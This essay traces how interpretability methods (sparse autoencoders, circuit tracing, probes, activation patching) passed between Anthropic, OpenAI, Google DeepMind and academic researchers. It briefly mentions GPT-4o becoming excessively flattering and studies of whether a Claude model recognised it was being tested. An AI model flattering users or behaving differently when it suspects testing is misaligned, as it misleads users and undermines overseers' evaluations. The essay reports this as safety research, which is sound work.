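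The argument had partly reversed by August 2025, when Potts wrote his essay for a meeting organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire. Potts was answering critics who said that interpretability was not improving models, and he promoted H3 as a success. He wanted more such successes, while Nanda had hoped in 2023 that the field would not give high status to making models better. Potts found it harder to defend interpretability's record on safety. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering, for example, OpenAI identified the problem by looking at the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, with no known help from studying circuits or activations. Olah had expected safety benefits to come before capability gains. On Potts's account, the safety benefits were still to come, although the capability gains he could trace to induction heads were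 in state space models, not in the leading transformers.

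## Whether rival labs built on the work

Researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI have repeatedly used Anthropic's interpretability results, and Anthropic has used theirs. This alone doesn't show that open publishing made a difference. Chris Olah would have taken his methods from Google to OpenAI in 2018 even if he had never published them. Collaborations between labs, such as the work on activation atlases, depended more on an agreement between companies than on a public paper. The best evidence for the value of publishing comes from people who read another lab's result and used it without having worked with its authors. Few cases are entirely independent, because interpretability is such a small field.

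### People who changed employers

Olah started at Google Brain as an intern in 2015 and led OpenAI's interpretability team from 2018 to 2020 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Who is Chris Olah?*, 2026). He then left with the group that founded Anthropic. Shan Carter took the same route, announcing activation atlases for Google in March 2019, co-writing *Zoom In* at OpenAI a year later, and helping to recruit for Anthropic's team by April 2024.

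Neel Nanda moved in the other direction, from Anthropic to Google. He worked under Olah at Anthropic, left to do independent research, and was about to join DeepMind when he appeared on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, in February 2023. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain later that year, so Nanda brought Anthropic's methods to the company where Olah had started. He now runs its mechanistic interpretability team.

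| Researcher | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | Google, 2015–2018 | OpenAI, 2018–2020, then Anthropic |
| Ludwig Schubert | Google in 2018 | OpenAI by March 2019 |
| Shan Carter | Google in March 2019 | OpenAI by March 2020, Anthropic by April 2024 |
| Neel Nanda | Anthropic in 2021 | Independent, then DeepMind from about February 2023 |
| Tom Lieberum | University of Amsterdam in 2022 | Google DeepMind by July 2023 |
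| Hoagy Cunningham | Outside Anthropic in 2023 | Anthropic by April 2024 |
| Jeffrey Wu | OpenAI in June 2024 | Anthropic by January 2025 |
| Wes Gurnee | Outside Anthropic in early 2024 | Anthropic by September 2025 |

So few people worked in the field that a few researchers changing jobs could change a whole lab's direction. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that the world had perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them on its own team. Training newcomers also spread the methods. According to 80,000 Hours, by 2025 Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years.

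Explicit collaboration between the companies seems to have been rarer. One example is the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Its authors included Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, Arthur Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind, and many academics. Agreeing on a list of open questions requires much less trust than running an experiment together, which Google and OpenAI did in 2019.

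### Google's warning about language models

In April 2021, before Anthropic had published anything on transformers, seven researchers at Google tried the neuron-by-neuron approach on BERT, a language model Google had released in 2018. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) started from the idea that a neuron's activation might show whether a meaningful concept is present. It noted that this idea had been fruitful for image networks, citing *Zoom In* and work by two other groups.

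For "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" (2021), Google researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated each neuron in BERT's last layer. Neuron 221 at first seemed to be about song titles, because the top sentences from a set of Quora questions all asked what a particular song meant. But the top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

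The team then checked how common this was. Annotators looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences strongly activated anything. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), compared with 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14%). But they also found one for 27 of 33 random directions (82%), which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text.

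Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences. Sentences about similar things have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences that score highest in any direction therefore tend to come from one small neighbourhood and resemble each other, whatever the direction represents. They recommended that researchers test an interpretation on several datasets before believing it.

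*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) was independent uptake, since none of its seven Google authors had co-written the Olah articles it cited. It reported a problem, which was more useful to the field than another success. A year later, Elhage and colleagues found a related problem, that passages that strongly activate a neuron can hide its other meanings. By then one of the seven, Martin Wattenberg, had a post at Harvard and was working with Anthropic on *Toy Models of Superposition*.

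### A circuit in a model with 70 billion weights

Anthropic's first transformer paper explained models with at most two layers. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a language model with 80 layers and 70 billion weights. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions.

Choosing the right letter was a separate skill from identifying the right answer. When the researchers scored the models on the letter, Chinchilla got 68% right and a version with 7 billion weights got 26%, about chance. The smaller model got 32% when scored on the text of the answer instead, so it could apparently identify a few of the answers but not match them to letters.

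To find the parts responsible, the team used Elhage and colleagues' account of the residual stream to calculate how much each part adds directly to the logits. Of roughly 5,200 heads and MLP layers, 45 supplied 80% of the total positive contribution to the correct letter.

They checked these 45 components with activation patching. In this method, researchers run the model on a question whose answer is, for example, B, but replace one component's output with its output from a question whose answer is D. If the model now favours D, the component carries information about which letter is right. Replacing all 45 outputs together recovered almost all of the model's performance.

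Several of the heads attended to the correct letter and copied it. The researchers suspected that these heads identified the letter by something like its position in the list, such as "the third item". This explanation fitted fairly well for ordinary questions labelled A to D, but only partly when the labels were random letters. The methods for locating a circuit therefore worked on a model of useful size, but the researchers still did not fully understand how the heads identified the correct letter.

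It is hard to say how independent the Chinchilla study was of Anthropic. Lieberum, who co-wrote it, had tested induction heads as a master's student by working from Anthropic's published paper. But Nanda, another co-author, had helped write the Anthropic mathematical framework that the study relied on.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders are a clearer case because they became popular after most of the relevant researchers had stopped working together. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and an outside group led by Hoagy Cunningham both tried to undo superposition by using sparse autoencoders to look for features in language models.

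The autoencoder is a small network trained on another model's activations. It turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of feature activations, f, and then tries to rebuild the original:

f = ReLU(Wₑ x + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Wₑ and W_d are tables of weights, bₑ and b_d are biases, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, written dᵢ. Training reduces a loss with two parts, which Anthropic gave in April 2024 as

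loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over many examples. The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total activation of the features, and λ sets its strength.

The penalty favours using few features. For example, let x be (1.6, 1.2) and λ be 0.1. An autoencoder with a feature in the direction (0.8, 0.6) can rebuild x exactly by giving that feature an activation of 2, for a penalty of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. One with separate features in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs activations of 1.6 and 1.2, for a penalty of 0.1 × (1.6 + 1.2) = 0.28. Training favours the single feature because its penalty is lower.

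The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because the autoencoder could otherwise halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues had prevented this by fixing all the lengths at 1.

Researchers have to choose λ, and no value is obviously right. In one of Anthropic's tests, on a one-layer model with 131,072 features, raising λ from 5 to 10 reduced the average number of active features from 39 to 20 but doubled the reconstruction error.

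### OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4

OpenAI had first tried to automate the naming of neurons. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short description of what activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the description scored well if the predictions matched the real activations. Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, who had worked with Olah on the Circuits thread, were co-authors, so this was partly the original team continuing its work at OpenAI.

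A year later OpenAI adopted Anthropic's autoencoder much more directly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) took the design of Bricken and colleagues as their baseline and tried to improve it. The penalty in that design causes training to make every activation slightly too small. In the example above, if the feature's activation drops from 2 to 1.95, the error rises to 0.0025 but the penalty falls to 0.195, so the total falls.

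OpenAI's version, called TopK, has no penalty. It keeps the k largest feature activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so researchers choose the number of active features directly. This gave better reconstructions for the same number of active features. The idea came from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used TopK to train an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. They also reduced the share of dead features, which stop activating during training and waste computation. In their autoencoder 7% of the features were dead, compared with about 65% of the 34 million features in one that Anthropic had trained earlier.

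The OpenAI researchers openly reported how much their autoencoder missed. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a measure used in earlier papers. That measure compares the damage with the damage from deleting the activations altogether, which is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

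OpenAI researchers also used Google's warning about BERT to criticise OpenAI's earlier method of scoring explanations. They said it depended too much on recall. One feature activated on "stop" at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" scored highly. If "stop" appears 100 times in a text, 20 of them in those phrases, the explanation covers all 20 cases that activate the feature, so its recall is 100%. But it also wrongly predicts activation in the other 80, so its precision is only 20%.

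The paper by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI is probably the best example of a rival lab building on published work. Two of its nine authors, Goh and Alec Radford, had worked with Olah on CLIP, and Goh had explored a similar way of finding features in 2016. But Anthropic's design dated from 2023, after Olah had left OpenAI, so OpenAI could not have got it from his time there. In April 2024 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic posted an informal note on how autoencoders improve with more computing power, and by June Gao and colleagues had already followed its approach in one of their main experiments.

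OpenAI released its code and the autoencoders for GPT-2, and other groups used the improvement. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 that follow the TopK design. OpenAI has also applied the method to safety. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe comparing a model before and after harmful fine-tuning to find the features that changed most. They credit Cunningham's group and Anthropic as well as OpenAI's own paper.

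### Gemma Scope and DeepMind's second thoughts

Training autoencoders for every layer of a model is expensive, which kept many academics from studying them. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind released a ready-made set. It covers every layer of the 2 and 9 billion weight versions of Google's public model Gemma 2, and some layers of the 27 billion weight version. These autoencoders use a function called JumpReLU, which removes small, doubtful activations by setting any that don't exceed a learned threshold to zero, and leaves the larger ones unchanged.

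Gemma Scope 2 followed in 2025. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as covering the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Gemma Scope 2 combines sparse autoencoders with transcoders, which are similar but predict a layer's output from its input.

By then Nanda's team had become less enthusiastic. In a progress report of March 2025, it found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler tool, the linear probe, at recognising harmful requests of kinds that were not in the training examples. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority. A probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to give the probability that, say, a request is harmful:

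p = σ(w · x + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher has to supply labelled examples, so a probe can only find what somebody already knows to look for. An autoencoder needs no labels and might turn up something unexpected. But for a known danger the probe has an obvious advantage, since its training aims at exactly the right distinction, while an autoencoder may split that distinction across many features or lose it in the reconstruction error.

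In July 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". According to his interviewer, Wiblin, he had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely but now thought partial understanding could help if developers combined it with other safeguards. That December, Nanda (2025) wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team would choose projects by whether they helped with a concrete, measurable safety task.

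Nanda based part of the case for this change on an Anthropic study of whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised that it was being tested. In that study, a simple adjustment to the activations worked better than more complicated methods. DeepMind therefore used an Anthropic result as a reason to spend less effort on a technique that Anthropic had made popular. This still counts as building on the work, because DeepMind learned more by testing the method seriously and then dropping part of it than it would have by only citing it.

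### OpenAI's networks with few connections

In late 2025 another OpenAI team, led by Leo Gao, published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The paper starts from Anthropic's superposition hypothesis, but the team chose to train new models that would be easier to read. Anthropic had tried something similar with softmax linear units in 2022. By April 2024 it believed that this had been the wrong approach to superposition, although it was starting a new group to look for more interpretable designs.

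In the sparsest of OpenAI's models, only about one weight in 1,000 differs from zero. After each training step, the team kept the largest weights in every table and set the rest to zero. For each of 20 simple Python programming tasks, the team then removed as many parts of the model as possible while it could still do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

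One circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A first attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. In a hypothetical example, two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, and the second head may miss the nested list. The researchers predicted from this that long lists would cause the model to make errors, and they did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the finding was not limited to one small, unusual network.

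Gao's team also criticised newer work from Anthropic, which explains a model's calculations using features extracted by a second network. They argued that the resulting circuits may partly reflect the second network rather than the original model. Their own method avoids this, but it produces models that need a lot of computing power, and the team doubts that these will ever match the best ordinary models.

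### What Anthropic took from other groups

The work that OpenAI criticised was circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025. The researchers replace a model's MLP layers with transcoders, so that features which are easier to name do the work of the neurons. They then run a prompt and hold the attention shares fixed, as Elhage and colleagues had done with small models in 2021. Each feature's direct effect on a later one is then simple to calculate:

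effect = activation of the first feature × weight connecting the two

If a feature for "Texas" has an activation of 2 and its connection to a feature for "Austin" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1 to the "Austin" feature. A program calculates all these effects for one prompt and draws the largest ones in a diagram.

Parts of Anthropic's circuit-tracing method came from outside the company. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to find circuits in 2024, and Anthropic's version also used DeepMind's JumpReLU. When Anthropic's tools became public in May 2025, outsiders could use them to trace circuits in Google's Gemma 2, with transcoders that DeepMind had released as part of Gemma Scope.

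Anthropic's researchers also read work by their critics. In an April 2024 update, they reviewed an experiment by Wes Gurnee, whom Anthropic later hired. Gurnee had replaced GPT-2's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions and compared the damage with that from random changes of the same size. The reconstructions did significantly more harm, so their errors were not just harmless noise. In the same update, Anthropic reported its own tests of how strongly features affect a model's predictions. Anthropic also discussed an academic method for finding circuits made of autoencoder features and cited DeepMind's work on a faster form of activation patching.

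The exchange continued in 2026, although not all of it involved rival companies. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests one of the models OpenAI had released. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights have a meaning of their own, unlike in an ordinary small model. Anthropic was still developing sparse autoencoders in June, when it posted a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

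Anthropic has also built what it calls a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter, explains that auditors want to read thoughts a model never expresses, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. OpenAI's neuron explanations from 2023 had a similar goal, but that doesn't show that they led to Anthropic's work.

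### The researchers whom the history leaves out

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, dispute that the whole field grew from the one group whose ideas this account has so far followed from company to company. Researchers who worked on language were publishing detailed analyses of neural networks by 2016. They held a popular workshop on the subject from 2018, and their main conference gave it its own track in 2020. They had already studied individual neurons and attention heads, and had changed activations to test their effects.

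Olah introduced the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" while working on images, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. The approach was new in that field. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, when his group turned to language in 2021, it was continuing work that others had been doing for years, and it often didn't mention them. They credit the induction heads paper with a real advance, because earlier researchers had mostly described attention heads one at a time and Anthropic explained how two work together.

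The usual history omits earlier academic work, including early uses of activation patching, a method DeepMind used on Chinchilla. In a popular guide, Nanda credited the method to a 2022 paper, but two academic groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Language researchers had also been using sparse codes since at least 2018. In 2023 the researcher Jacob Andreas joked online that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Many guides for newcomers start their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022, so students may never come across the earlier research.

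Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community and have an interest in its reputation, but anyone can check the dates of their examples. They also discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda before publishing it. Their account makes it much less likely that language-model interpretability would not have existed without the Google, OpenAI and Anthropic papers. It doesn't undermine the clearest cases of uptake, because Gao and colleagues state that they took their baseline from Anthropic.

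The dispute also shows that research published on one's own website can miss academic readers. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs and forums, in online chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Anyone could read the blogs, but many academics did not know that a community was doing this research. The Distill editors had argued in 2021 that a good article no longer needed a journal. That was true for readers at rival labs, who followed Anthropic's site closely, but less true for language researchers who looked for new work at their own conferences.

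Citation counts can't establish how much each group built on the others' work. Saphra found that at a major machine-learning conference in 2020, papers citing the main computer-vision conference outnumbered those citing any of the leading language conferences by more than three to one. This may help explain why the older work on language went unnoticed, but it doesn't measure anyone's influence on interpretability. A simple count would also give equal weight to Google's citation of *Zoom In* for a general idea and OpenAI's citation of Anthropic for equations it used. It would include researchers' citations of their own work from a previous job as evidence of influence on a competitor. It would also include critics, since *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites an essay called "The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability" along with work from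 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
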